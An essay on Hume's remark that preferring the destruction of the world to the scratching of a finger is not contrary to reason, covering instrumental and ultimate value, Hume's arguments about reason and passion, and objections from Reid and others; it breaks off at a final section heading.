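# Hume's Preference for the Destruction of the World over the Scratching of a Finger: Instrumental and Ultimate Value

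## What Hume wrote, and the difference between instrumental and ultimate value

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) published the first two books of *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. The second book is about the emotions. In its section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", a sentence philosophers have argued about ever since.

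The dispute is over how far reason can judge what people want. Almost everyone grants that reason can show that a plan will fail or that a desire rests on a false belief. It is much less clear whether reason can also find fault with something a person wants for its own sake when they know all the facts. Hume thought it could not. His extreme example is preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, and if reason cannot condemn that preference, it is hard to think of one it could.

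Read literally, Hume's sentence describes a man who would rather the world end than have his finger scratched. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* instead describes someone "who prioritizes scratching her finger", as if to relieve an itch. The difference matters little, but in Hume's wording the scratch is a small pain that the man wants to avoid.

The sentence comes in the sixth paragraph of Book 2, Part 3, section 3. In that section Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He is arguing against the common view, with which he opens the section, that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that people are virtuous so far as reason wins. Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), one of the philosophers on the other side, held that denying the wrongness of killing an innocent person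 is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On a view like Clarke's, letting everyone die to save a finger from a scratch would presumably be among the clearest offences against reason, so Hume chose the case where his opponents had most reason to be confident.

### Reason, passion and preference

Hume uses "reason" more narrowly than most people do now. When people today call someone reasonable, they often mean that the person is fair, moderate or sensible, but Hume's "reason" includes none of these qualities. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, in the third book of the *Treatise* (1740), he defines it as "the discovery of truth or falshood". He divides it into demonstration, which compares ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, by which we learn from experience what causes what. He gives the example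 of a merchant adding up his accounts with somebody. The merchant uses arithmetic to find the total, but he wants the total only because he has debts to pay and goods to buy, and those wants don't come from the arithmetic.

"Passion", by contrast, is wider than the modern word. Hume, in *Division of the Subject*, the section that opens Book 2, counts as passions the feelings that arise from pleasure and pain or from the thought of them. A fit of gout is a bodily pain and so not itself a passion, but it brings on a train of them, grief and hope and fear. Desire and aversion are on the list too. Nor does a passion have to be stormy: it can fade until it is, "in a manner, imperceptible". A mild and settled liking for tea over coffee would qualify. (People often mistake such calm passions for reason, Hume thinks, because they make so little disturbance.)

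Hume never defines "prefer". In the paragraph about the finger he moves freely between preferring a thing, choosing it and having "a more ardent affection" for it, so he seems to mean that one desire or aversion outweighs another. Diaye and Lapidus, two economists who have compared Hume with modern decision theory, write that desire and will in his account of the passions correspond, by an "analytical link", to preference and choice in theirs. This reading fits Hume's later argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that reason can show which actions are useful and which are harmful, but that no one prefers the useful ones without some feeling.

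A preference in this sense is not a judgment about what matters more. A man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger need not believe that his finger is worth more than the world. He may agree that a scratch is a far smaller evil than universal death and still mind the scratch more.

In Hume's strict use, a thing is "contrary to reason" when it conflicts with what is true, so only something that can be false qualifies. He also allows a looser use, in which a passion is unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or leads the person to choose means that will not work. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains, he holds that strictly the judgment is at fault and not the passion. Later writers use "contrary to reason" for any failure of rationality. In the strict sense, Hume's sentence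 about the scratched finger follows almost at once, provided he is right that a passion is neither true nor false. The wide sense makes it a much bolder claim, because it then needs the further premise that people can fail in rationality only by getting something wrong about the facts. Most of the later argument is about that premise.

### The three examples

The scratched finger is the first of three examples in Hume's paragraph, and readers who know only that one tend to misjudge the passage. Hume names no opponent for any of them, so readers have to infer the target of each example from its content.

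Hume compares the destruction of the world, the largest loss anyone can name, with a scratched finger, one of the smallest. He says reason does not require anyone to prefer the scratch. If reason required people to care about things in proportion to their size, or to care at all about what happens to others, it would surely require that preference.

In the next sentence he says it is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his "total ruin" in order to spare "an Indian or person wholly unknown to me" the slightest uneasiness. For a British reader of 1739, the Indian was presumably about as remote as anyone could imagine. The beneficiary is not Hume's child or friend and has never done him a favour, so no personal tie explains the sacrifice. Hume is now denying that reason commands people to look after themselves, which a philosopher might still insist on after conceding that reason leaves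 them free to ignore others.

The stranger example is extremely unselfish, so nobody can fairly read the paragraph as recommending selfishness. Even the finger example illustrates selfishness poorly, since the end of the whole world would presumably kill Hume too. In the finger example, the world is destroyed to spare Hume a trivial harm, and in the stranger example, Hume is ruined to spare someone else one. Hume says that neither preference is contrary to reason.

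Most readers will probably find the man who lets the world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger monstrous, but the man who ruins himself to spare a stranger a moment's unease foolish, or perhaps saintly. Yet in both cases the harm is vastly greater than the harm avoided. The greater outrage at the first man is therefore probably at least partly moral, a response to what he is willing to do to other people rather than to a defect in his thinking. An argument that his preference is irrational needs some basis other than this moral reaction.

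In the last example Hume prefers his "own acknowledg'd lesser good" to his greater. This example is aimed at prudence, and the word "acknowledg'd" rules out the explanation that he has misjudged which good is greater. Hume treats this preference as ordinary. He says that a trivial good can produce the stronger desire because of its circumstances, much as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds from the right position. He doesn't say that the preferences about the finger and the stranger are ordinary. The paragraph doesn't commit him to thinking that anyone has ever had either of them, only to thinking that someone who did would not be contradicting any truth.

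The three examples show how far Hume's doctrine about reason and the will extends, but his reasons for the doctrine are elsewhere. He left all three out when he restated it in section V of his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757).

### Wanting something for its own sake

People want most things for the sake of something else. Hume's example, in the appendix to the *Enquiry*, is a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, Hume says, the man can give no reason, because this is "an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object". The man might also say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and his money for pleasure, but those reasons end too, at pleasure. Hume argues that the reasons cannot go on for ever, with each thing wanted only for the sake of the next, so something has to be desirable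 on its own account.

In this example, the man's preference for exercise over sitting still is instrumental, because he has it for what exercise leads to. His preference for being free of pain is ultimate, meaning he has it for its own sake. Other writers call such preferences final, intrinsic or terminal. People can want the same activity in both ways. For example, many people who run for their health also like running.

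How we can criticise the preference in Hume's finger example depends on whether it is instrumental or ultimate. Suppose a man would sooner see the world end than take a scratch because he believes the scratch would become infected and condemn him to an eternity of torment. His preference is instrumental, and all sides of the debate can criticise it because it depends on a false belief about causes and effects. Suppose instead that he knows exactly what a scratch is like and what the end of the world would involve, expects nothing further to come of either, and still prefers the end of the world. This preference is ultimate, and the philosophical dispute is about whether it can be criticised even though it doesn't depend on a false belief.

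Hume's regress argument does not settle that dispute. It shows that a person who justifies each want by a further want must stop somewhere, but not that every stopping place is equally good, or that a want can be criticized only for failing to serve another want. Hating pain is an unusually easy stopping place to accept, because nearly everyone stops there. Caring more about a scratch than about the death of every living thing is much harder to accept, and it takes a separate argument to show that the two have the same rational standing.

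Philosophers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this distinction concerns where a thing's value comes from, the thing itself or some other source, and is separate from whether someone values the thing as an end or as a means. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, amends the details but keeps the two distinctions apart, with cases where they diverge. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is worth having only for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although according to Langton the bear has no value at all. Langton also describes a man who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so instrumental and ultimate value do not quite cover every way of caring about a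 thing. According to *A Distinction in Value* (1999), several philosophers besides Korsgaard hold that some final values, the values things have as ends, are not intrinsic.

Hume's sentence is about a person's attitude. Saying that a man has an ultimate preference for the world's destruction over a scratch does not settle what the world is worth. A critic may believe, perhaps rightly, that the world has enormous intrinsic value, but would still have to show that this value makes it a failure of reason not to care about the world.

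### What Hume did not claim

Hume claims only that the preference is not contrary to reason. He does not claim that it is reasonable or acceptable, though readers often confuse these three claims.

Hume denies that the preference is reasonable. He writes in Book 3 that passions and actions cannot be "either contrary or conformable to reason", since they cannot be true or false. For the same reason, the ordinary person's preference to take a scratch to save the world is not rational in Hume's sense either. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, makes the related point that Hume does not call actions rational at all, against economists and others who credit him with the view that a choice is rational when it best satisfies the chooser's desires.

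Hume uses different terms to judge whether the preference is acceptable. "Actions may be laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable", he writes, and he concludes that praise and blame must have a source other than reason, which he finds in feeling. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions about this passage, Hume does not rule out a basis for condemning the person in the example; he thinks only that reason alone cannot supply one. He would not disagree with someone who finds the preference appalling.

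Philosophers have used the example for two opposite purposes. Some accept Hume's account of reason, or something close to it, and use the example to illustrate its consequence that a person can have any ultimate ends, however arbitrary, without making a mistake in reasoning. Others use it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a refutation by way of an absurd consequence. They agree that Hume's account implies that the preference is not contrary to reason, but they think it obviously is, so they reject the account.

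Neither use is worth much without further argument. The illustration depends on the account of reason behind it, so it will not persuade a critic who thinks reason does more than discover truths. The refutation needs the premise that the preference is irrational. Horror at the preference does not establish that premise, because Hume shares the horror and explains it as moral feeling. A test of rationality that people have grounds to accept apart from this example could settle the dispute, if the preference passes or fails it.

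Philosophers have proposed quite a few such tests, listed here from least to most disputed. The first are checks on belief and on the choice of means, which Hume himself allowed when speaking loosely.

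## Checking the beliefs and the means behind the preference

People often call fears, hopes and wishes unreasonable. Just before the sentence about the finger, Hume concedes that this criticism has some basis in two kinds of case.

### The two senses of "unreasonable"

Hume allows a passion to be called "unreasonable" in two cases. The first is when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a mother grieves because she wrongly believes that her son has drowned. The second is when someone acting on the passion misjudges what causes what and chooses "means insufficient for the design'd end", as when someone tries to cure a fever with sugar pills. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) illustrates the two senses with a wish to wear a garlic necklace, based on a belief in vampires, and a wish to keep away from the edge of a precipice in case it turns to whipped cream.

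Read strictly, the sense concerned with false beliefs covers mistakes about whether a thing exists, but not mistakes about what it is like. In Book 3, Hume widens it to include a person who expects pleasure or pain from something that has no tendency to produce it. His example is a man who wants a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but is really disagreeable. The man is wrong about the fruit, and he may also be wrong about how to reach it. Hume says these are the only two errors he can make. The wider version suits the finger example better, because people are much more likely to be wrong about how badly a scratch will hurt than about whether scratches exist.

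Another fruit example, from Book 2, helps explain why Hume blames the judgment and not the passion even in these cases. If someone convinces him that the fruit does not taste as good as he thought, he says, "my longing ceases", without anyone having to argue against the longing itself. Likewise, if he wants to perform an action only because he thinks it will get him something, he stops caring about the action once he learns that it won't. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) made a similar distinction. The blog post *inherited irrationality* (2009) quotes him on a person who wants to smoke because of an irrational belief: "the irrationality is in my belief, not my desire."

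A desire can survive the correction of the belief behind it. Brett and Paxman (2008), in *Reason in Hume's Passions*, question the closely related claim that a desire disappears once the person thinks nothing can satisfy it. They point out that people in grief go on wanting what they believe to be impossible. A man could likewise learn that scratches are harmless and go on dreading them. According to Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, such a man makes no mistake on Hume's view. Millgram imagines someone who realises that a persimmon is unripe and will taste chalky but still wants to eat it. The person's belief is correct, and Hume's account gives no ground for criticising the desire that remains. On this reading, people's desires usually follow their corrected beliefs because of how people are built, not because reason requires it.

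Hubin calls a desire "basic" if it does not currently depend on another desire together with a belief, however it began. He imagines a woman who has come to associate taps so strongly with the pleasure of a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. The man who still dreads scratches may similarly have begun to dread them because of a false belief about infection. If the dread remains after a doctor has corrected that belief, it is now an ultimate aversion, and checking his beliefs will no longer reveal anything wrong with it.

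It is also unclear which beliefs count as faulty. Hume writes of false judgments, whereas Hubin, restating him, writes of irrational beliefs, and a belief can be false without being irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, describes a hotel guest who falsely believes that the building is on fire. Parfit says it may be rational for the guest to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. The reverse can also happen. Suppose, as *inherited irrationality* does, that the evidence about smoking is misleading and that smoking is in fact good for people. A smoker who believed this would have a true belief, but would still be irrational to act on it when all his evidence pointed the other way. Hume's wording would make the guest's fear unreasonable but not the smoker's choice, while many people would probably judge the reverse.

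### Asking "what for?"

The simplest way to find the beliefs behind a preference is to keep asking the person "what for?" until they have no further answer. The man in Hume's *Enquiry* who exercises for his health believes that exercise keeps him healthy and that sickness hurts, and either belief could be wrong. He can give no reason for hating pain, so there is no further belief to check.

A person can also want something for more than one reason. If the man also wants his health for his work but turns out not to need it for that, he will still want to be healthy, because sickness will still hurt. Refuting the first reason a person gives may therefore leave the preference in place, because the person may have another reason for it.

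Hume's regress argument rules out answers that go on forever. He doesn't discuss circular answers, but they would be no better. A man who wanted exercise only for health, and health only so that he could exercise, would have no reason to pursue either.

Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), an Irish philosopher who taught at Glasgow, used the regress argument before Hume did, in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (1728), which the Online Library of Liberty reproduces. Hutcheson points out that people who ask for the reason for an action may want to know what moves the person to do it or why anyone should approve of it. He calls the first kind of reason "exciting" and the second "justifying." A man who loves luxury has an exciting reason to pursue wealth, which is that wealth buys pleasures. A justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war is that the war protects one's countrymen.

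Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, takes Hutcheson's term "exciting reason" to mean a fact about an action that leads a person to do it, provided that the person knows the fact, reasons without mistakes and meets no interference. On Hutcheson's view, a person can have such a reason only if they already have some desire that the action would serve.

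Hutcheson then argues that people cannot have exciting reasons for their ultimate ends. An exciting reason for wanting something shows that it leads to something else the person wants. If an ultimate end needed such a reason, it would have to lead to a further end, and so would not be ultimate. People would then desire one thing for another "in an infinite Series". Hutcheson credits Aristotle with the distinction between ends people desire for themselves and ends they desire for the sake of something else.

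His own examples do not all end in the person's own pleasure, as Hume's chains do. He asks why a benevolent man would risk his life in a just war. The man replies that it is good for his country, and that he serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind. If his concern for the happiness of mankind is disinterested, he can give no further reason for it. So the regress argument does not support selfishness.

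Hutcheson also considers the objection that the happiness of a thousand people is greater than that of one, so anyone who desires happiness must desire the thousand's more. He replies that this truth will move only a person who already cares about other people. A hundred stones are also greater than one, but that will not persuade a man "who has no desire of Heaps" to pile them up. Similarly, a person who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch can agree that the world is vastly bigger than a finger and contains vastly more happiness, without changing that preference. An opponent may still say that these truths ought to move the person, but they do not correct any false belief, because the person already accepts them.

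Tilley notes that Hume owed a good deal to Hutcheson's book, though scholars disagree about how much. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper reads both philosophers as holding that reason finds the means to final ends but plays no part in choosing those ends.

Someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger might have a reason for avoiding the scratch, a reason for wanting the world destroyed, or both, so we should ask "what for?" about each. For example, someone who thinks the end of the world will carry everyone to paradise may hardly care about the scratch. We should then check the belief about paradise.

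### Four people who share the preference

Suppose four people each say they would rather the world ended than suffer a scratched finger, but they give different reasons.

One man believes that a scratch on his finger would release a plague that would keep every living thing in agony forever. He thinks a quick end would be kinder. His preference is instrumental and rests on a false belief, so it is unreasonable in Hume's loose sense. If he were convinced that there was no plague, he would presumably take the scratch. If he believed in the plague because scientists he had every reason to trust had shown him forged results, he would be like Parfit's hotel guest, and many philosophers would call him rational but misinformed. Hume says that people who make such mistakes are "more to be lamented than blam'd". He also observes that falsehood does not come in degrees, so a mistake that loses someone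 the world is no more false than one that loses him an apple.

Yet this man prefers the world's destruction to endless agony for everyone, not to a mere scratch, and many people would agree with him. If his belief about the plague were true, there might be nothing wrong with his preference.

A second man wants to keep his finger unharmed. When someone asks him how the destruction of the world would help, he says that nothing would then be left to scratch it. He has forgotten that his finger is part of the world. This is as plain a case of insufficient means as one could ask for, since destroying the world would do far more damage to the finger than the scratch would. Judged by what he himself wants, the scratch is much the better option, because a scratched finger heals. His preference fails the check on means, and pointing out the mistake should be enough to reverse it. (If he saw the mistake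 and still chose destruction, Hume's description would no longer clearly fit him, because it includes misjudging causes and effects. Whether reason requires even taking the means to one's ends is a separate dispute.)

A third man wants only that no scratch should occur, and does not care what else happens to the finger. He could prevent a scratch equally well by putting on a thick glove or by pressing a button that destroys the world, and he presses the button. This is sufficient for his end, since there will be no scratches once there are no fingers, though almost everyone would call it a ridiculous way to avoid one. He need not have a false belief either, since he may know that the glove would have worked. Hume's wording covers means that fail to achieve the end, but not absurdly disproportionate means that achieve it. In Book 3 Hume mentions "foolish conduct" that delays a project it was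 meant to advance, but pressing the button delays nothing.

Hutcheson's wording comes closer to covering the man with the button. He says that a person acts reasonably if, with true opinions about what the available actions will lead to, he gets the most of what he desires with the least of what he is averse to. If the man has any fondness for his friends, his house or his meals, he has thrown them away for nothing and fails this standard. If he cares only about avoiding the scratch, it is harder to say what he has wasted, because he doesn't mind losing the world.

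A rule against wasteful means is easy to add to Hume's two checks, but it is a different sort of check. We can judge whether a means is sufficient by knowing what causes what. To judge whether it is wasteful, we must also know how much the person minds losing what it uses up, which involves testing the preference against the person's other preferences.

If a man presses a button that destroys the world to avoid a scratch, when he could have worn a glove, his mistake is choosing the button over the glove, not preferring the world's destruction to the scratch. Without the glove, his only options are the destruction and the scratch. If he still presses the button, nobody can accuse him of overlooking a better way to get what he wants.

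The last of the four is a woman who minds the scratch more. She knows that it will sting for a minute and heal within the week, and that the end of the world will kill everyone, herself included. She has no glove, expects nothing further to come of either outcome, and says her preference serves no further end. She has no false belief to correct, and she is not relying on the destruction as a means to something else, which it might fail to bring about. She therefore passes both of Hume's checks. Hubin makes the general point that only derivative desires, those a person has because of some other desire, can be irrational in the way Hume allows.

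She does have to know what a scratch feels like. If she had never had one and imagined it as unbearable agony, she would expect a pain that the scratch has no tendency to produce, which is a mistake on Hume's account in Book 3.

Weltman (2021), in *Reason is the Slave to the Passions*, draws the same contrast with a person who jumps out of an aeroplane without a parachute. Hume could call the jump irrational if the person falsely believes they can fly, but not if they want more than anything to see whether they can. Weltman also says that letting the world be destroyed is "rational" for someone who minds the scratch enough. That goes further than Hume, who says only that the preference is not contrary to reason.

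Hume fairly clearly has someone like this woman in mind. Just before the finger example, he says that when a passion involves neither false suppositions nor insufficient means, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". He means the example to illustrate that remark, so it must concern someone who passes both checks.

Hardly any real person who expressed the preference would be like her. Most would probably believe in something like the plague, or have overlooked something as obvious as the finger. It is hard even to imagine someone with the preference without imagining a delusion that would explain it, so readers who find the preference obviously irrational may be reacting partly to the delusion. Hume's claim is about the woman, who has no delusion. To show that her preference is not unreasonable in any other way, he needs his argument that no ultimate preference is contrary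 to reason.

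## Hume's argument that no ultimate preference is contrary to reason

In the paragraphs before the scratched finger example, Hume gives two arguments that are easy to confuse. The motivational argument is that reason cannot move people to act, or hold them back, without the help of a passion. The representation argument is that a passion cannot conflict with the truth, because it does not represent anything. Hume's best-known line, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", concludes the motivational argument, but the finger example depends on the representation argument.

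### The motivational argument

Hume's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Reason only compares ideas or learns from experience what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas never moves anyone to act by itself. It affects what people do only by helping them work out causes and effects.
3. Learning that one thing causes another moves people only if they already care about one of the two.
4. So reason alone can never produce an action or an act of will.
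5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and anything that could supply that impulse could also produce an act of will if nothing opposed it.
6. So reason alone can never oppose a passion.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose a woman learns that salt melts ice. She will probably buy some if she is afraid of slipping on her front path, but the discovery gives her no motive if she doesn't care about the ice or its effects. Her reasoning directs a concern she already has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this part of Hume's case is largely empirical, and the last two steps are a corollary of it.

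If Hume is right, what people describe as a struggle between reason and passion is a struggle between two passions. A man who wants to hit someone for insulting him may stop when he remembers that he could go to prison, but the thought wouldn't stop him if he didn't mind prison. Hume says that people have "strength of mind" when their calm passions prevail over their violent ones. The calm passions he lists include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil".

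Hume's own psychology raises a difficulty for the third step. He says that aversion arises from the prospect of pain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory holds that the idea of a future pain produces aversion only if the person believes the pain is coming. People often reach such beliefs by reasoning. A man who works out that a pan handle must be hot no longer wants to touch it, so reason seems to have given him a new aversion. Hume can reply that the conclusion has this effect only because the man already minds being burned, and that reasoning did not make him mind it. An opponent could answer that a disposition to react to a belief is not a further passion, and that some of these dispositions might belong to reason.

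### The representation argument

The representation argument is not about what pushes people to act. Hume gives it in a single short paragraph, which Lee, in *The "original existence" argument (Treatise 2.3.3 5)*, breaks down into premises. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. A thing is contrary to reason only if it represents something and does not resemble what it represents.
2. Every passion is an "original existence".
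3. An original existence is not a copy of anything.
4. Whatever is not a copy does not represent anything.
5. So no passion is contrary to reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

The phrase "original existence" comes from Hume's general theory of the mind. He divides everything in the mind into impressions, such as the sight of a red apple, and ideas, such as the memory of that apple. Ideas are fainter copies of impressions, and they represent what they copy. Passions are impressions. When Hume is angry, he says, his anger has no more reference to anything else than his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". Hume thinks that a passion is like the face of someone sitting for a portrait. Unlike the portrait, the face cannot be a bad likeness of anything, because it isn't a picture.

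Hume's paragraph does not state the fourth premise. In *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, Cottrell (2021) explains that many scholars supply it because they think Hume explains all mental representation by copying. Cottrell doubts that Hume held this theory, partly because it does not fit his account of how people catch passions from one another by sympathy. If a woman becomes sad because her friend is sad, her sadness comes from her friend's and resembles it, which seems to make it a copy. The theory would then imply that her sadness represents something, even though it is a passion. Cottrell also finds no clear evidence in Hume's later works that he accepted a copying theory.

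The premise that a representation must be a copy of what it represents is doubtful, whoever held it. An architect's drawing of an unbuilt house represents the house but cannot be a copy of it. The representation argument therefore needs a better account of why passions cannot be false.

Hume uses both arguments again at the start of Book 3, where he asks whether people tell right from wrong by reason. In *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden summarizes the motivational argument there: morality influences what people do and feel, reason alone cannot, and so moral distinctions do not come from reason. Pigden warns against confusing this with Hume's more famous remark, later in the same section, about writers who pass from "is" to "ought" without explanation. He thinks neither argument depends on the other.

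In Book 3, Hume extends the representation argument from passions to acts of will and to actions, which he calls "original facts and realities". The finger example describes only a preference for the destruction of the world. If the extended argument works, a person who acts on that preference and destroys the world does nothing contrary to reason either, as long as the act does not rest on a false belief.

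### Why the finger example depends on the representation argument

In the paragraph right after the representation argument, Hume says that only the judgments of the understanding have any reference to truth, and infers that a passion can be contrary to reason only so far as some judgment accompanies it. He introduces the finger example there to illustrate this inference.

The motivational argument would not have been enough, because it shows at most that reason cannot stop someone from preferring the destruction of the world. Reason might still be able to find fault with that preference, just as a doctor can discover that a patient's blood pressure is too high even though the discovery does nothing to lower it.

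The example could also survive the failure of the motivational argument. Suppose Hume is wrong about the third step, and most people who believe that everyone is about to die will want to prevent it, even without any earlier concern for others, because the belief alone produces the desire. The well-informed woman who minds a scratch more than the end of the world shares this belief, but it gives her only a weak desire to prevent the deaths, or none. She is unusual, and perhaps frightening, but she still believes nothing false. Showing that beliefs can move people by themselves would therefore refute an important claim of Hume's, but it would not show that her preference is contrary to reason in his strict sense.

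### Are passions about anything?

The obvious objection to the representation argument is that anger and desire are about things. People are angry with a brother for breaking a vase, or afraid of a dog. Cottrell remarks in a note that even thirst, one of Hume's own examples, seems to refer to whatever drinks would quench it. Hume could not have described the preference in the finger example without mentioning a finger and the world.

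Hume may not have meant to deny this. Many readers think he held that passions contain no ideas and so have no objects, but according to *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002), he never says that they contain no ideas. Cottrell describes another possibility in the case of pride. On Hume's account, people are proud of themselves, and their pride involves an idea of themselves, but the idea and the feeling are separate things in the mind. A defender of Hume could likewise say that the woman who dreads a scratch has an idea of the scratch, which may be perfectly accurate, and a separate feeling of dread.

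A better reply is to accept that desires have content but deny that they represent anything as true. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a shopping list, perhaps written by his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they have different purposes. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective has made a mistake and should correct his list. If "butter" is on the shopping list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it.

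Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to fit the world. A desire is like the shopping list, because the person who has it wants the world to fit the desire. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is a well-known defence of a broadly Humean view of motivation, explains the difference by what normally happens to each state when the person sees that the world doesn't match it. A man who believes there is milk in the fridge normally stops believing it when he sees that there isn't. If he wants there to be milk in the fridge, he normally goes on wanting it, and may go out and buy some.

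The same applies to preferences. The wife might have written "butter, or margarine if they have no butter", which ranks two things without describing either. The woman who dreads the scratch ranks the end of the world above it. If her finger is scratched and the world survives, her preference is unsatisfied, but she has not been wrong about anything.

This gives Hume's defenders a shorter argument. A mental state conflicts with the truth only if it represents something as being the case when it is not. An ultimate preference does not represent anything as being the case, so it does not conflict with the truth. Hume's defenders no longer need to claim that only copies represent, or that passions are about nothing.

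Some philosophers would still argue that a desire represents something as being so. Graham Oddie, in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), treats desires as experiences of value, so that wanting a thing is a way for it to seem good. On this view, the end of the world seems less bad to the woman than the scratch, but it may not be less bad. Hume's third example, the man who prefers what he admits is his lesser good, counts against any theory on which preferring a thing means judging it better. It counts less against Oddie, because a thing could seem better to someone who judges it worse, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. But the woman's desire could be an illusion of this kind only if one outcome were worse than the other whatever she wanted, and Hume's opponents would have to establish that separately.

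### Can a state be irrational without being false?

Even if a preference is never false, it does not follow that a preference is never irrational. Intentions show the gap. Imagine a man who intends to spend the whole of Saturday in Edinburgh and also intends to spend the whole of Saturday in London. He has booked both hotels and has forgotten neither booking, and he knows that he can't be in two places at once. Neither intention is false, since an intention has the same direction of fit as a shopping list. But there is clearly something wrong with his planning, and it looks like a failure of rationality. (There would be nothing wrong with merely wanting to be in both cities, as people want incompatible things all the time.)

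Hume speaks of contrary passions, but he means that they push a person in different directions. He says little about plans for future action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the will as merely the impression people feel when they knowingly give rise to an action.

A defender of Hume could trace the fault to the man's beliefs if anyone who intends to do something believes that he will do it. The man would then believe that he will be in Edinburgh all day and also that he will be in London all day. At least one of those beliefs must be false, and so contrary to reason by Hume's own standard. But people often intend things that they doubt they will manage, such as giving up smoking. If the man thinks he has about an even chance of getting to each city, his beliefs may be consistent even though his plans conflict.

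Beliefs can also be irrational without being false. The smoker's belief happens to be true, but it is irrational because all his evidence is against it. Since Hume's standard of truth and falsehood applies most naturally to beliefs, and does not cover every fault even there, it would be surprising if showing that preferences cannot be false were enough to show that they cannot be irrational.

None of this convicts the woman who dreads the scratch. The traveller's intentions are irrational because he has two that conflict, and smokers' beliefs can be irrational because they ignore evidence. A single ultimate preference, considered alone, does not conflict with another preference, and it is not obvious what evidence for it would be. The step from "not false" to "not irrational" is invalid, but her preference may still be free of any rational fault. (If the step were valid, it would presumably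 also excuse people who will not take the means to their own ends, and interpreters disagree about whether Hume would accept that.)

### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) thought that Hume had won the argument by changing the meanings of words. In *The Principles of Action*, a modernised text of the third of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid (2011) complains that Hume calls every motive a passion. In ordinary speech, Reid says, a passion is a desire or feeling strong enough to cloud a person's judgment and weaken self-control. A man who has suffered an injury may think calmly about what compensation to ask for, or he may be so angry that he can think only of revenge. He resents the injury in both cases, but people would call his resentment a passion only in the second.

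Reid makes the opposite complaint about "reason". He thinks people have always understood reason to regulate both what they believe and what they do. Regulating action includes judging ends, and he names two that only a rational being could have, duty and what is good for a person on the whole. A young child or an animal pursues whatever attracts it most at the moment, but an adult can consider the past and the likely consequences and form an idea of what would be good for her over her whole life. Hume excludes the judging of ends from reason and counts the concern for one's good as a passion. Reid grants that reason then serves the passions, but only because of how Hume has used the words.

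Hume's text supports much of this. He includes the "general appetite to good" among his calm passions. He also says, in the motivational argument, that reason is "nothing but the discovery" of the connection between causes and effects, a definition that already rules out reason judging ends. But he in effect admits that he is departing from common usage by saying that people do not speak "strictly and philosophically" when they talk of reason fighting passion.

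Reid also has a reply to the motivational argument that does not depend on the meaning of words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics* explains, he distinguishes a motive's psychological strength from its rational authority. Someone may have a very strong urge to scold the family because one of them has left the kitchen lights on all night again, but the urge has little authority because acting on it would cause a quarrel over something a timer would fix. Hume's argument about impulses and contrary impulses concerns strength. Even if reason never supplied the stronger impulse, Reid could say that people can judge, in his words, "what ends are most worthy to be pursued".

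The woman who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch fails Reid's standards in two ways. The end of the world would kill her too, so it is not good for her on the whole. Causing it would also be about as serious a breach of duty as anyone could commit, since Reid thinks people ought to do as little harm as they can to the society of mankind.

It is less clear that Reid has shown these to be failures of reason. He argues, plausibly, that nobody could form the idea of their good on the whole without reason. But nobody could form the idea of chess without reason either, and people who understand chess but have no wish to play it are not irrational. Reid adds that human beings are so made that they pursue their good as soon as they have the idea of it. Hume could agree, because he too thinks that people have a general desire for good. Reid is inclined to go further and say that a thinking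 being could not have the idea of good without desiring it, but he offers little argument for this. He also claims that concern for one's good ought to prevail over particular desires, which he considers too obvious to prove. Hume disagrees, and uses the example of a man who prefers his lesser good to deny that reason requires this.

Reid does show that Hume's conclusion holds only for Hume's own narrow sense of "reason". Hume's argument, repaired with direction of fit, gives good grounds for thinking that an ultimate preference is not a mistake of fact, unless desires turn out to represent their objects as good. Anyone who thinks the woman's preference is irrational in some other way has to say what the failure is and why it is a failure of reason, but anyone who denies that there is another way also needs an argument.

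## Whether reason requires even taking the means to one's ends

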